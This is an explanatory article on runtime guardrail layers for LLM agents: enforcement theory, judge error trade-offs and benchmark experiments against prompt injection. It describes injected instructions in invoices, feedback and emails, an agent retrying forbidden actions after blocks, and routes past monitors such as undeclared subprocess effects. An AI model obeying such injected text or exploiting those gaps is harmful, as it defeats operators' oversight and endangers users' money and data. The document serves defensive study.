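# Guardrail Layers in LLM Agents: Enforcement, Audit Trails and Mandatory Deployment

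## What a guardrail layer is and where it sits in an agent

A guardrail layer is software that checks each action an AI agent proposes before the action takes effect, and records the proposal, the decision and the result. An AI agent here is a language model with tools that let it change files, send messages or move money. The layer runs separately from the model and applies a policy, which is a set of rules written by the people responsible for the agent. It can block a forbidden action regardless of what led the model to propose it. Researchers also call such layers runtime guardrails, gates or agent firewalls. The idea comes from computer security in the early 1970s, when engineers wanted to run untrusted programs on shared computers. People disagree today about how much such a layer can guarantee and whether the law should require those who deploy agents to run one.

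### The agent loop

On its own, a language model turns text into more text. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) describes it as a function with no side effects and no notion of an action. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, turns it into an agent. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. The model returns either a finished reply or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, such as `transfer(recipient, amount)`. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the function, appends the result to the conversation and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a reply.

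*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) divides one such loop into six phases. The harness sets up the instructions and tools, assembles the conversation so far, queries the model, routes the output to the user or to a tool, collects the tool's result, and checks whether the conversation exceeds a size limit. If it does, the harness compacts it before the next round.

The word "harness" has no settled meaning. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) uses it for everything around the model, but notes that some writers separate what engineers assemble beforehand from what runs later. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) includes safety permissions among the concerns of harness design, which makes a guardrail layer part of the harness. The label matters little as long as the check runs outside the model.

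The model in an agent reaches a bank account or a mail server only through a harness. *SkVM* (2026) describes the harness as sitting between the model and the operating environment and dispatching the model's calls. The guardrail layer acts after the model issues a call and before the harness runs it. The enforcement point is where the layer holds an action until a decision arrives. In most current systems, the harness forwards the call with little or no checking, according to *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026).

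### One transfer, step by step

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works with an assistant that sends email and transfers money for a user under three rules:

1. It must never email personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
2. Its transfers to any one recipient must never exceed a fixed cap in a day.
3. After the user revokes its access, it must send nothing further.

Suppose the cap is 500 euros and the assistant has already paid a plumber 250 today. The user asks it to pay the plumber's second invoice, for 200. The model proposes a transfer with the plumber's name and the amount as arguments. The harness passes this proposal to the guardrail layer and waits.

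The layer now looks up whether the user has revoked access, what day it is, and how much the plumber has received so far today. None of these facts comes from the model. In Ray's version, a trusted clock supplies the day. This is a sensible precaution, since Li and colleagues found that three widely used coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI) accepted a time returned by a tool. The layer then checks that *s* + *v* ≤ *c*, where *s* is the sum already sent to this recipient today, *v* is the new amount and *c* is the cap. Here 250 + 200 = 450, which is under the cap of 500, so the layer allows the transfer.

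The layer should count the 200 against the cap before any money moves. *Agenra* (2026) describes an agent authorization system whose core deducts quota in this way before the tool runs. If the layer updated the total only after the bank had confirmed, a second request for 200 could arrive in the meantime, be checked against the old total of 250 and pass as well, and the plumber would receive 650 that day. Once the layer has reserved the amount, the harness calls the bank and the result goes back to the model. The layer then completes its log entry, which records the proposed call, the figures it looked up, the verdict and the bank's response.

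Later the plumber bills another 100. Paying it would bring the total to 550, so the layer cannot allow the transfer as it stands. It can deny the transfer, change it or refer it to a human. Allow, deny, change and refer are the four verdicts. A change, such as cutting the amount to 50, is safe only if the new action follows all the rules, and it may not help if the plumber wants the whole bill paid. Ray formally defines the layer as a function that takes the history of completed actions, the proposed action and any scores from a judging model, and returns allow, deny or change. Because the history contains only completed actions, a denied transfer does not count toward the cap.

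When the guardrail layer refers an action to a human, the agent's loop stops. In the system that Yuan and colleagues built, no tool runs and no query goes to the model while a reviewer looks at the tool's name, its full arguments and the warning signs. The software checks for a decision every two seconds, for up to five minutes. The layer can then look up the reviewer's answer like any other fact. *Agenra* states that its monitor confirms that an approval exists and uses it up, but does not check whether the reviewer's judgement was sound. If the reviewer denies the action, the task continues, and the model receives the refusal as a result and may propose something else.

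The layer can also fail. Suppose it cannot reach the database that holds today's totals. A fail-closed layer denies the transfer until the database returns, so the plumber has to wait for payment. A fail-open layer allows the transfer and cannot enforce the cap until the fault is fixed, so anyone able to cause the fault could switch off the rule. Fail-open mistakes are also likely to go unnoticed for longer, because a wrongly allowed payment looks normal, while a wrongly refused one brings a complaint. However, a fail-closed layer can delay urgent actions, and an operator may reasonably choose differently for a calendar reminder and a bank transfer.

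### Prompts, training and text filters

Operators can write the same three rules into the prompt at the start of the conversation, but the model receives them in the same stream as everything else. Li and colleagues point out that the model cannot tell the operator's rules from a message the user typed or text a tool fetched. This makes prompt injection possible, where the model wrongly treats text in a document, web page or tool result as an instruction. For example, an invoice might contain a line stating that the daily cap no longer applies. That line may well change what the model proposes, but it does not change a cap that the layer stores where no tool result can overwrite it.

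Safety training adjusts a model's parameters so that it is less likely to propose harmful actions, and good training leaves a guardrail layer with fewer to stop. But training doesn't guarantee safe behavior, and it happens before deployment, when nobody knows this user's approved recipients or how much the plumber has received today. Guardrail designs rest on a more pessimistic assumption. Yuan and colleagues treat the model as untrusted, as an operating system treats the programs it runs, whether a bad call comes from an injected instruction or a mistake in the model's own reasoning.

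A filter on the model's text checks only the words a user will read, so it misses a transfer made alongside a harmless reply. It is also a poor fit for the rule on personal data. The filter might recognise a passport number, but the rule depends on who receives it, and the recipient is an argument of the tool call. *Kairos* (2026) instead proposes a monitor at the boundary between the agent and the outside world. The monitor holds back the agent's effects on stored data and third parties, but does not cover replies to the user.

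### Recording afterwards and checking beforehand

Yuan and colleagues describe an agent asked to summarise customer feedback. One piece of feedback contains an injected instruction, and the model issues a database command that deletes a table. Monitoring platforms such as Langfuse and Arize can record that command, but only after the attempt. The table in this example holds an audit log, so the command could also delete the evidence.

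How much the timing of a check matters depends on the action. *Kairos* separates effects on stored data from effects on other parties. The system can hold a file change in a staging area, inspect it, and discard it if it breaks a rule, leaving no effect visible from outside. An effect on another party is irreversible once it leaves the system. This applies to emails, and to transfers unless the bank or the recipient helps undo them. The paper argues for checking just before an effect becomes permanent, because this adds less overhead than stopping every proposal if violations are rare. The check still happens before the effect, and a log entry written after a transfer is not a substitute for it.

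Logs are still necessary because they let an operator find out why a bad transfer passed and correct the policy. A denied transfer also leaves no record at the bank, so without a log nobody could show that the layer had blocked it. The log's value as evidence depends on who can alter it.

### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Commercial systems had controls against accidents, but they could not withstand a hostile program written by a legitimate user. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of a panel of specialists, described a reference monitor that every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program has to pass through. The monitor checks each attempt against a table of permissions, with a row for each user or program, a column for each object,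 and cells listing the permitted operations, such as reading or writing. Such a table could easily hold the assistant's approved recipients, but enforcing its daily cap would also require a running total.

Anderson attached three requirements:

- The mechanism must always run. If some programs escape it, they become part of the security apparatus and need the same scrutiny.
- Nobody must be able to tamper with it, because a mechanism that an attacker can alter protects nothing.
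- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise there is no way to know that it works correctly in all cases.

Anderson's example of failure was GCOS III, an operating system then in use. Most of it ran in a state that suspended the hardware's memory checks, test break-ins had succeeded, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too large to analyse. By 1975 security engineers called the first requirement complete mediation, and they warned that a system that remembers the result of an earlier check must update it when permissions change. If the layer enforcing the assistant's third rule looks up the user's consent in the morning and reuses the answer all day, it will keep allowing transfers after the user revokes access at noon.

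A language model cannot meet these requirements by itself. Nothing forces it to apply a rule from its prompt before each call, and the rule may be lost when the harness compacts a long conversation. An attacker can tamper with its behavior without breaking into the system, because every document the model reads becomes part of the input that determines its next output. The model's billions of parameters also do not form a program that an analyst could check rule by rule. Li and colleagues conclude that rules in a prompt satisfy none of Anderson's criteria and that the monitor has to stand outside the model. They also compared agents with operating systems more broadly, using 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. Agents had a full counterpart for 11 and lacked 65, most of them protections.

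Putting the check outside the model is necessary but not enough to satisfy Anderson's criteria. *Kairos* objects that a monitor at the point where the harness dispatches tool calls can check only the actions an agent declares. A program that the agent has started may do things that never appear as tool calls. Yuan and colleagues accept a similar limit. Their layer attaches to existing software libraries without any change to the agent's code, and it does not cover calls that bypass those libraries. A layer's coverage is the share of an agent's possible routes to an effect that pass through an enforcement point, and it depends on where a product places the layer.

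Anderson saw little chance of making a system secure by retrofit, so he would have been wary of such additions. He allowed a partial exception for a database query system on an existing machine. It could be secure if it checked every reference to the data and did not let users write general programs, though hidden flaws in the underlying software would remain a risk. An assistant whose only tools are email and transfer is close to that case. A coding agent that can run arbitrary commands is much closer to the general-purpose systems that Anderson thought nobody could certify.

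### Two families of check

The layer can apply two kinds of test at the enforcement point. A deterministic check is a rule that runs as ordinary code and always gives the same result for the same inputs. The daily cap, the revocation rule and the search for a name on the approved list are all deterministic checks. A model judge is a second machine-learning model that scores whether an action breaks the policy; the layer then compares the score with a threshold. Ray assigns the phrase "contains personal data" to a judge because its truth depends on what an email means. A judge will sometimes allow a forbidden action (a miss) or deny a permitted one (a false block), and moving the threshold generally reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Code can also be wrong, but it fails the same way each time, and a reader can find the faulty line. Judges also bring back part of the problem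 that moving the check out of the agent was meant to solve. For example, the model-based permission monitor that Li and colleagues tested received text that the agent controlled.

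## Theory: which rules such a layer can enforce

Even with all its facts right, a deterministic check has to decide before anyone knows what the agent will do next, and some rules depend on what the agent does next. A model judge has the same limit and also makes mistakes about the current action. Both limits have precise mathematical descriptions. Many other rules can't even be stated in a form that software can check.

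### Safety properties

A run is the sequence of actions that a program or agent takes, and it may be infinite. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it reaches a point after which no further actions can restore compliance. Formally, let *P* be the set of runs that obey the rule. *P* is a safety property if, for every run *σ* outside *P*, there is a number *i* such that every run that begins with the first *i* actions of *σ* is also outside *P*. "Safety" is a technical term here, and a safety property need not be about preventing harm.

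The assistant's daily cap is a safety property. Once the plumber has received 550 euros against a cap of 500, no later action can change the fact that the cap was breached. The rule against sending anything after revocation is also a safety property. But "a confirmation must eventually follow every payment" is not, because a payment still unconfirmed after a year could be confirmed tomorrow, so no finite record of the agent's actions can prove a breach.

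The main theorem, proved in Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), is that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it works by following a program's steps and stopping the program when its next step would break the policy. Reference monitors work this way. The proof rests on the information a monitor has. A monitor observes a single run, so the policy must be one that each run obeys or breaks by itself. The monitor cannot see future steps, so it must not allow a violation on the assumption that later steps might repair it, because the program might end first. If it rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many steps.

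The restriction to single runs excludes many rules about secrecy. A user may want her emails to reveal nothing about her salary. Whether an email does so depends on what it would have contained if her salary had been different, and therefore on runs that never took place. A monitor can only enforce a stricter rule that implies the one she wants. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending any message after it has read a file. The monitor for this rule needs just two states, "no file read" and "file read", and it blocks all messages in the second, including many harmless ones. A monitor that blocked everything would protect the salary too, so a proof that a layer enforces a rule is of little use unless we also know what else the layer blocks.

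Schneider's theorem sets only an upper limit, since monitors cannot enforce some safety properties either. "Nobody may wait more than an hour for access" is a safety property because a breach is detectable as soon as the hour is up. But a monitor cannot prevent that breach by stopping the program, since time keeps passing. Similarly, a layer that only blocks actions cannot ensure that an operator's agent answers complaints within a day, because it cannot produce an answer.

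Schneider showed that several monitors running side by side enforce all their rules at once, so an operator can write and test the cap and the revocation rule separately.

### Holding actions back

A monitor that can suppress a program's actions and insert actions on its behalf can enforce more rules than one that can only stop the program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied such monitors, called edit automata, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005). They required a monitor to be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of any run that already obeys the rule, so a monitor that blocks everything does not qualify.

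An edit automaton can enforce the rule about confirmations. When the program tries to pay, the automaton holds the payment back and returns a result as if the payment had gone through. If the program later issues the confirmation, the automaton releases both together. If no confirmation comes, no money moves, and nothing observable from outside breaks the rule. Database transactions work in a similar way, as does the staging area for file changes that *Kairos* proposes.

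The automaton holds back actions until they form a compliant sequence, releases them, and starts again. This technique works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. A rule is a renewal property if an endless run obeys it exactly when the run is compliant at infinitely many points. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some other rules.

Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot hold back an action while pretending it has happened if the action needs the outside world to take effect. For example, it cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the program to receive the reply, and then decide whether the email should have gone out. An agent makes this problem worse because the model chooses its next action based on the last result. If the layer held a payment to a plumber but returned an invented bank reference, the model might send that reference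 to the plumber.

Overlapping obligations are a further problem. Ligatti and colleagues consider the rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens. A program that always opens a new resource before closing the last can obey this rule forever without ever having all its resources closed at once, so an edit automaton that preserves the order of actions never reaches a point where it can release the actions it is holding back. The same problem arises with payments if each needs its own confirmation and a new payment always goes out before the previous confirmation arrives. An edit automaton can enforce the simpler rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment, because a single confirmation then settles all the payments before it.

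### A gate before irreversible actions

Ray gives the corresponding theory for agents whose actions cannot be undone. He calls the layer a gate, and for this result he assumes that every fact it looks up is correct. A gate must be sound and transparent, as in the work on edit automata, but it has to be transparent at every step: it may not delay or alter any action in a run that obeys the rule. Ray proves that such a gate can enforce a rule exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate's memory can keep track of whether the run so far is still compliant. (He sets aside rules that no run could obey.)

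One direction of the proof constructs a gate that updates its memory after each completed action, works out where the next proposed action would lead, and refuses it if the result would be a breach. The other direction shows that a gate can enforce only safety properties. If a rule is not a safety property, some endless run breaks it even though every finite beginning of that run could still continue into a compliant one. The gate cannot distinguish the two runs at any step, so it has to allow each action and therefore allows the whole forbidden run.

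The memory in Ray's model consists of a fixed set of modes, a fixed number of stored values, and a counter for each key, such as a recipient's name. The assistant's three rules make different demands on it:

- The daily cap needs one counter for each combination of recipient and day. A new day creates a new counter at zero, so the gate never has to reset anything, but it does need a clock it can trust. A gate that could store names but not count could not enforce the cap.
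- The revocation rule needs a single flag that changes when the user revokes access. The theorem takes for granted that news of the revocation reaches the gate in time.
- The rule about personal data needs no memory. The gate looks up the recipient and asks whether the email contains personal data. If the answer were always correct, the gate would enforce this rule as reliably as the cap. In practice the answer comes from a judge, and the theorem gives no assurance about that.

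The rule about confirmations fails the test because the gate can be wrong whether it allows or blocks a payment. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and the money is already gone. If it blocks the payment, the confirmation might have come a minute later. Ray shows that letting the gate change actions does not help, since a different payment breaks transparency and an equivalent one has the same problem. Choosing at random does not help either. In the theory, referring the payment to a human helps only if that person always returns an action that keeps the run compliant, and Ray makes no claim about real reviewers.

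An operator can often replace such a rule with a safety property that serves much the same purpose. The operator could bar the assistant from paying until the plumber has confirmed the amount, or from making a new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed. Both are easy to enforce, though the second does not guarantee that any confirmation arrives. In Schneider's commercial example, the monitor can likewise block every action by the seller except delivery once a customer has paid, but the seller may stop without delivering.

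### Checking the rules themselves

Operators also want to catch bad rules before using them. One simple test is whether a set of rules could ever block anything, since a rule that never fires is probably a mistake. Ray proves that this question is undecidable for a sufficiently rich rule language, meaning that no program can answer it correctly for every rule set in that language.

Once the rule language has two counters that can go up, go down and be compared with zero, no tool can determine for every rule set whether it ever blocks anything. Two such counters are enough to imitate any computer program. Ray turns each program into a rule set that blocks something if and only if the program eventually halts, so a tool that could determine this for all rule sets would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

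The undecidability result applies only to analysing the rules in advance. A gate can still run them, because each individual decision is a short calculation. A tool may also be able to analyse many particular rule sets, though not all of them.

Ray also describes a restricted language in which the question always has a computable answer. Its counters only go up, and each rule compares a single counter with a fixed number. The daily cap fits this language. The tool can treat all totals above 500 as the same, so it has only finitely many values to check. It also needs to check only one recipient, since the recipients' totals do not affect each other. The analysis can still take a long time in the worst case, but the memory it needs grows only polynomially with the length of the rules. Revocation rules, quotas and rules that require login before access also fit. The language excludes a rule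 that no supplier may receive more than another, because it compares two running totals, and a cap on a total that refunds can lower, because counters cannot go down.

Even a full analysis would not show that a rule captures what its author meant. Schneider notes that his rule against sending after reading a file works only if the definition of "send" covers every way a program can send a message, including obscure ones. A rule that forbids an assistant to email personal data to a stranger would not stop it from putting the data in the reference line of a one-cent bank transfer.

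### Misses, false blocks and the best possible trade

Lowering the score at which the layer blocks an action reduces misses and increases false blocks. The information available about an action determines the lowest false-block rate that any method can achieve at each miss rate. Plotted against the miss rate, these minimum rates form a curve that Ray calls the frontier.

The best method follows from Neyman and Pearson's 1933 work on statistical tests. It ranks everything the judge might observe by the ratio of its frequency among forbidden actions to its frequency among permitted ones. It blocks the observations with the highest ratios first and continues down the list until the miss rate is low enough. Any other method with the same miss rate would allow some high-ratio observations and block lower-ratio ones instead, which causes at least as many false blocks.

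The frontier is the best result over all methods of turning the available information into a decision, so no wrapper using the same information can beat it. Those methods include asking a judge the same question several times, taking a vote among several judges, and adding a second stage that reviews doubtful cases.

Wrappers can still be useful, because real judges may fall well short of the frontier. If the first judge reads an email badly, a second judge reading the same email may do much better, although it is still limited by what the email contains. A wrapper that receives only the first judge's score faces a much tighter limit, because no processing can recover what that judge overlooked.

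Better information can move the frontier by improving the best possible method, but a particular judge may fail to use it. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of proposed actions. Each pair contained the same action, instructed once by the user and once by a tool's output, so nobody could tell the two apart from the action alone. When the judges also received the source of the instruction, the largest of three models gave the unauthorised version the higher score in about 97% of pairs, counting ties as half. The smallest did no better than chance.

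### When forbidden actions are rare

Even when a judge's error rates are low, most of the actions it blocks can be permitted ones. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are forbidden, and the judge misses 5% of forbidden actions and blocks 1% of permitted ones. On average, it would block about 100 permitted actions and 9.5 forbidden ones.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
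| Forbidden actions | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Permitted actions | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |
| All actions | 109.4 | 9,890.6 | 10,000 |

On average the judge blocks 9.5 forbidden actions and about 100 permitted ones, so only about 9% of its blocks are correct. A reviewer who received every blocked action would approve roughly ten for each one worth stopping, and might well start approving out of habit. For half of the blocks to be correct, the false-block rate would have to fall to just under 0.1%.

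The proportion of blocks that are correct depends heavily on how common forbidden actions are. If 1,000 of the 10,000 actions were forbidden, perhaps because the agent was under attack, the same judge would make 950 correct blocks and 90 false ones, so about 91% of its blocks would be correct. A proportion measured on a test set full of attacks is therefore a poor guide to ordinary use.

The chance of at least one miss also grows with the number of forbidden actions. If each has an independent probability *β* of getting through, the chance that at least one of *n* gets through is 1 − (1 − *β*)ⁿ, or about 40% when *β* is 5% and *n* is 10. Independence is a strong assumption, since a judge that has missed an action once will probably miss a near-copy of it too. Still, a miss rate acceptable for calendar entries may be far too high for bank transfers, where one miss could empty the account.

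### What a calibrated guarantee promises

An operator can choose the threshold from data with conformal risk control. Suppose there are 39 past examples of forbidden actions and the target miss rate is 10%. The operator sorts the examples by score from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the fourth score, because 10% of (39 + 1) is 4. If the next forbidden action is of the same kind as the examples, its score is equally likely to fall into any of the 40 positions before, between or after theirs. Four of these positions lie below the threshold, so the chance of a miss is 4 in 40, or 10%. This holds regardless of how the judge works or how its scores are distributed.

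The guarantee holds on average over many possible sets of examples and many future tasks. An unlucky set of 39 can give a threshold with a higher miss rate, and the guarantee provides no way to detect this. It also doesn't cover false blocks, so a layer can satisfy it by blocking everything. A 5% target needs at least 19 examples of forbidden actions, and with fewer, blocking everything is the only option. When Ray calibrated 23 judges on halves of a set of 35, the 5% target led to a threshold that blocked every action for every judge.

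Longer tasks need more data. If an operator wants at most a 5% chance of any forbidden action during a 20-step task, the simplest approach is to allow a 0.25% chance per step, which takes at least 399 examples. Calibrating on complete tasks avoids dividing the 5% among the steps. But the examples must then resemble future tasks from start to finish, and an operator may have very few complete tasks that contain a violation.

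The guarantee also depends on future violations resembling past ones, and an attacker has reason to make them differ. Ray gives a bound for this case. If an attacker can raise the judge's miss rate by at most *η* at any step by altering what it reads, the chance of a forbidden action over *H* steps is at most *δ* + *Hη*, where *δ* is the original target. With a target of 5% and 20 steps, an increase of one percentage point at each step raises the bound to 25%. Using the formula requires a proven upper limit on *η*, but Ray's attacks establish only a lower limit.

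### Blocking changes what comes next

All these calculations treat the agent's proposals as fixed, but the model receives the refusal and may try something else. Ray shows why this matters with two systems that behave identically when no layer is running. After a block at the first step, one system stops, while the other may propose a new forbidden action. A layer that must let nothing forbidden through needs to block only once in the first system but must keep blocking in the second, which causes more false blocks. An operator cannot tell which system they have from data collected without a layer, however much they collect.

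Ray then ran an agent on 949 tasks with and without a judge. Attacks succeeded in 4.7% of tasks without a judge and 0.4% with the stricter of two judges. The stricter judge blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate comparison of 389 matched tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the stricter judge and 5 succeeded only with it. For the more lenient judge, the counts were 29 and 22, so it prevented only slightly more attacks than it seemed to introduce. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a judge as proof that blocking changed what the agent did next. Ordinary variation between runs could account for some of them, but in either case counting blocked attacks overstates the benefit.

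A layer can do better if it remembers its own refusals, as a small example that Ray worked out exactly shows. The judge gives 40% of first proposals a high score and the rest a low score. Of the high-scoring proposals, 80% are forbidden, compared with 20% of the low-scoring ones. If the layer blocks a proposal, the agent makes one more attempt, which always gets the same low score. Yet 60% of the attempts that follow a blocked high-scoring proposal are forbidden, compared with 2% of those that follow a blocked low-scoring one.

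When the risk of a forbidden action is held to 5% per task, a layer that stores the first score wrongly blocks an average of 0.55 actions per task. A layer that uses only the current score and the step number wrongly blocks 0.86, and one with fixed thresholds wrongly blocks 1.14. The daily cap does not need to count denied transfers, since no money moved, but a judge that ignores them loses evidence about the next proposal.

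### From norms to rules

Organisations usually start from norms such as accountability or fairness, which somebody has to turn into rules. In *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, Koch (2026) proposes a method for deciding which norms belong in a runtime layer. He asks whether the harm must be prevented in advance, whether the necessary facts are available before the action, whether the rule is clear-cut, how much social or ethical judgement it requires, how hard a mistake is to undo, and whether a log can show clearly what the control did. Koch applies the method to an imagined procurement agent that compares quotes and drafts purchase orders, but has not tested it on a real deployment.

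The organisation requires human approval for purchases above 5,000 euros, a rule that Koch rates as highly suitable for a runtime check. To make a requirement concrete, he breaks it into seven parts: who acts, what they do, what it affects, under what condition, what the layer decides, what evidence it keeps, and who is responsible. Here the agent creates a purchase order that commits the company's money. If the amount exceeds 5,000 euros, the layer refers the order to a human and stores the approval with a name and a time. The procurement department owns the rule. The software can look up what each part refers to.

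Even this rule can lose some of its meaning when it is turned into a check the layer can run. Two orders of 3,000 euros from the same supplier would each pass, although together they exceed the threshold. The layer could keep a running total for each supplier, as it does for the plumber, but somebody must then decide whether the total covers a day, a month or a project. Koch recommends checking whether a control preserves the original objective or has narrowed it into a misleading shortcut.

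Another requirement is that supplier rankings should remain fair, explainable and contestable. Koch considers this poorly suited to a runtime check, because "fair" is too open-ended to encode safely as a fixed rule. He assigns it instead to the design of the ranking method, periodic audits and human review of exceptions.

Schneider's theorem suggests a further reason why a monitor cannot exactly enforce some meanings of "fair", even if everyone agrees on the definition. Suppose fairness means that a small supplier would have received the same rank if it had been a large one with the same offer. As with the email about the salary, this depends on a run that never took place, so no monitor could enforce it exactly. An auditor can test it by submitting the same offer under different names and comparing the ranks.

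Other meanings are easy to check but may not be what the organisation wanted. The layer could refuse any order that lacks a written explanation of the ranking, but a poor explanation would pass. The organisation could also adopt a formula, say 60% for price and 40% for delivery time, and have the layer recalculate every ranking. That would reliably catch an agent that departed from the formula, but a person would still need to hear complaints from suppliers who think delivery time should count for more.

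## Experiments with written rules checked before each action

A rule derived from a norm must still be written in a form that software can run. Since 2025, researchers have built several rule languages and gates for agents and tested them on benchmarks with simulated tools. They usually measure how many forbidden actions get through and how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes.

### Writing the daily cap as a rule

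*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language in which each rule has three working parts. The trigger is an event, such as the agent proposing to call a particular tool. The check is a list of yes-or-no conditions, called predicates, which must all be true for the rule to apply. The enforcement is what the software then does: stop the agent, ask the user, run a prepared action, or send the model back to reconsider. In the paper's example, the software asks the user to confirm any transfer to someone outside the user's family.

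The assistant's daily cap would look like this:

```
rule @daily_transfer_cap
trigger
    Transfer
check
    would_exceed_daily_cap
enforce
    stop
end
```

Anyone can read this rule, but most of what it checks is defined in the predicate `would_exceed_daily_cap`, which a programmer has to write as a Python function that returns true if the payment would take the recipient's total for the day above 500 euros. AgentSpec gives such functions the user's request and the history of the current run. If the assistant paid the plumber 250 euros in a separate run that morning, the history won't include that payment, so the function must read the total from a stored record. The enforcement `stop` ends the agent's whole task, while `user_inspection` would let the user decide about this one transfer.

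Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent. One of these, an agent that writes and runs code, received 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories. Their results by category add up to 422 attempts to run code, of which the rules flagged 333. The rules flagged nothing in two categories, but Wang and colleagues found that the agent's code there did not contain the flaw in question. Without those two categories, the rules flagged about 91% of attempts, consistent with the reported figure of over 90%. For side-channel vulnerabilities, the rules flagged only 3 of 25 attempts. The researchers also inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of the 333 harmless, so about one flag in six was unnecessary even though every instruction was meant to be risky.

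The second agent controlled a household robot. Without rules it carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions, depending on the category, and with rules it carried out none. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The third agent, a driving system, obeyed traffic law in all eight test scenarios once the rules were active. Evaluating the predicates took one to three milliseconds for the code and robot agents, whose tasks took 10 to 25 seconds on average, so checks of this kind add little delay.

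The researchers wrote these rules from the risk descriptions in the test sets. The results therefore show that the language can express the rules and that the software applies them, but they provide little evidence about hazards that nobody had described.

### Permissions that can only narrow without approval

AgentSpec allows an action unless a rule catches it. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) by default blocks every tool call that no rule allows. A Progent rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. For example, it might allow `transfer` when the recipient is the plumber and the amount is at most 200. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it. By default, the error message sent to the model explains the block and repeats the user's task.

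Progent's conditions cover only the arguments of the current call. They can limit a single transfer to 500 euros, but they cannot enforce the daily cap because they keep no running total. This restriction lets software check whether a new Progent policy allows anything the old one did not.

Progent uses this comparison to adjust permissions during a task. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything an outsider could have planted. The model then proposes changes as the agent gets more information. In one example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy allows only a search for that email. One item on the list is to post a summary of recent emails to Slack, a messaging service, so the model proposes allowing the agent to read emails and post to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's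 Slack name, the model proposes limiting posts to that name. One of the recent emails turns out to contain an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

Each proposed policy change goes to an SMT solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions or proves that none exist. The solver searches for a tool call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. If there is no such call, the change takes effect at once because it grants no new permissions. Any other change needs approval. The limit on Slack posts therefore takes effect automatically, but permission to email the stranger needs approval, even if the injected text caused the model that writes the policies to propose it.

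Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement. It prevents the agent from gaining permissions without approval, but it does not help the approver decide. For example, the task needed the Slack tools, and adding them widened the agent's permissions. The solver cannot tell that request apart from one an attacker caused.

### Results on AgentDojo

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that gives an agent simulated tools for banking, Slack, travel booking and office work. Each of its 629 attack cases combines an ordinary user task with an instruction injected into a tool's output. The benchmark separately scores whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

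With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% and roughly preserved task completion. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded there used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Rules written by hand for this benchmark stopped all the attacks.

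In these headline tests the software approved every widening automatically. The authors chose this setting to represent a careless user, but it means the results mainly show how well a language model writes policies. They do not show what the protection against unapproved widening adds. Other AgentDojo runs are more informative on that point:

- The first policy alone, without any updates, brought the attack success rate down to 2.5%.
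- Denying every widening gave the lowest rate of the fully automatic settings.
- When a person reviewed the first policy and every widening, no attack succeeded.

Only 6% of the proposed changes would have widened the policy, so the reviewer had few decisions to make once the first policy was in place. But a reviewer in a controlled test is probably more attentive than a busy user.

Some attacks stay within the permissions a task needs. If a user asks the agent to buy a kettle, a seller might manipulate the agent into preferring their product, and the purchase would still follow the policy. Shi and colleagues put such attacks outside Progent's scope, along with attacks on the text of the agent's replies.

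### Facts from a model, decisions from code

Some rules depend on facts that ordinary code cannot easily extract, such as whether a bank account number came from the user or from a suspicious email. A layer could ask a language model whether to allow a transfer, but that would leave the security decision to the model. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a narrower task.

For each proposed action, the layer fills in a record with a fixed set of fields, each of which has a short list of possible values. Code fills the fields it can compute, such as whether the agent has already sent a bank transfer during this task. A language model fills the fields that require reading, such as the role of a recipient or the source of an argument. Further fields combine these values with "and", "or" and "not". Code then applies the rules to the completed record and returns the verdict.

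Suppose the assistant proposes to pay an account number that it found in an email. The model might label the recipient as a payee and the source as untrusted injected content, and a fixed rule would then deny the payment. The model never has to judge whether the payment is acceptable. But if the email misleads it into labelling the account number as the user's own choice, the code will apply a correct rule to a false fact. (Other designs track the origin of data in code instead.)

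GPT-5.5 drafted the rules for the main experiment over ten rounds, using tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and records of attacks, and people reviewed the drafts. After each round, a solver searched for a record for which the rules would permit something a stated safety condition forbids. If it found one, the rules were revised. A successful check proves that the rules satisfy those conditions for every possible record, but not that a record describes the real situation correctly.

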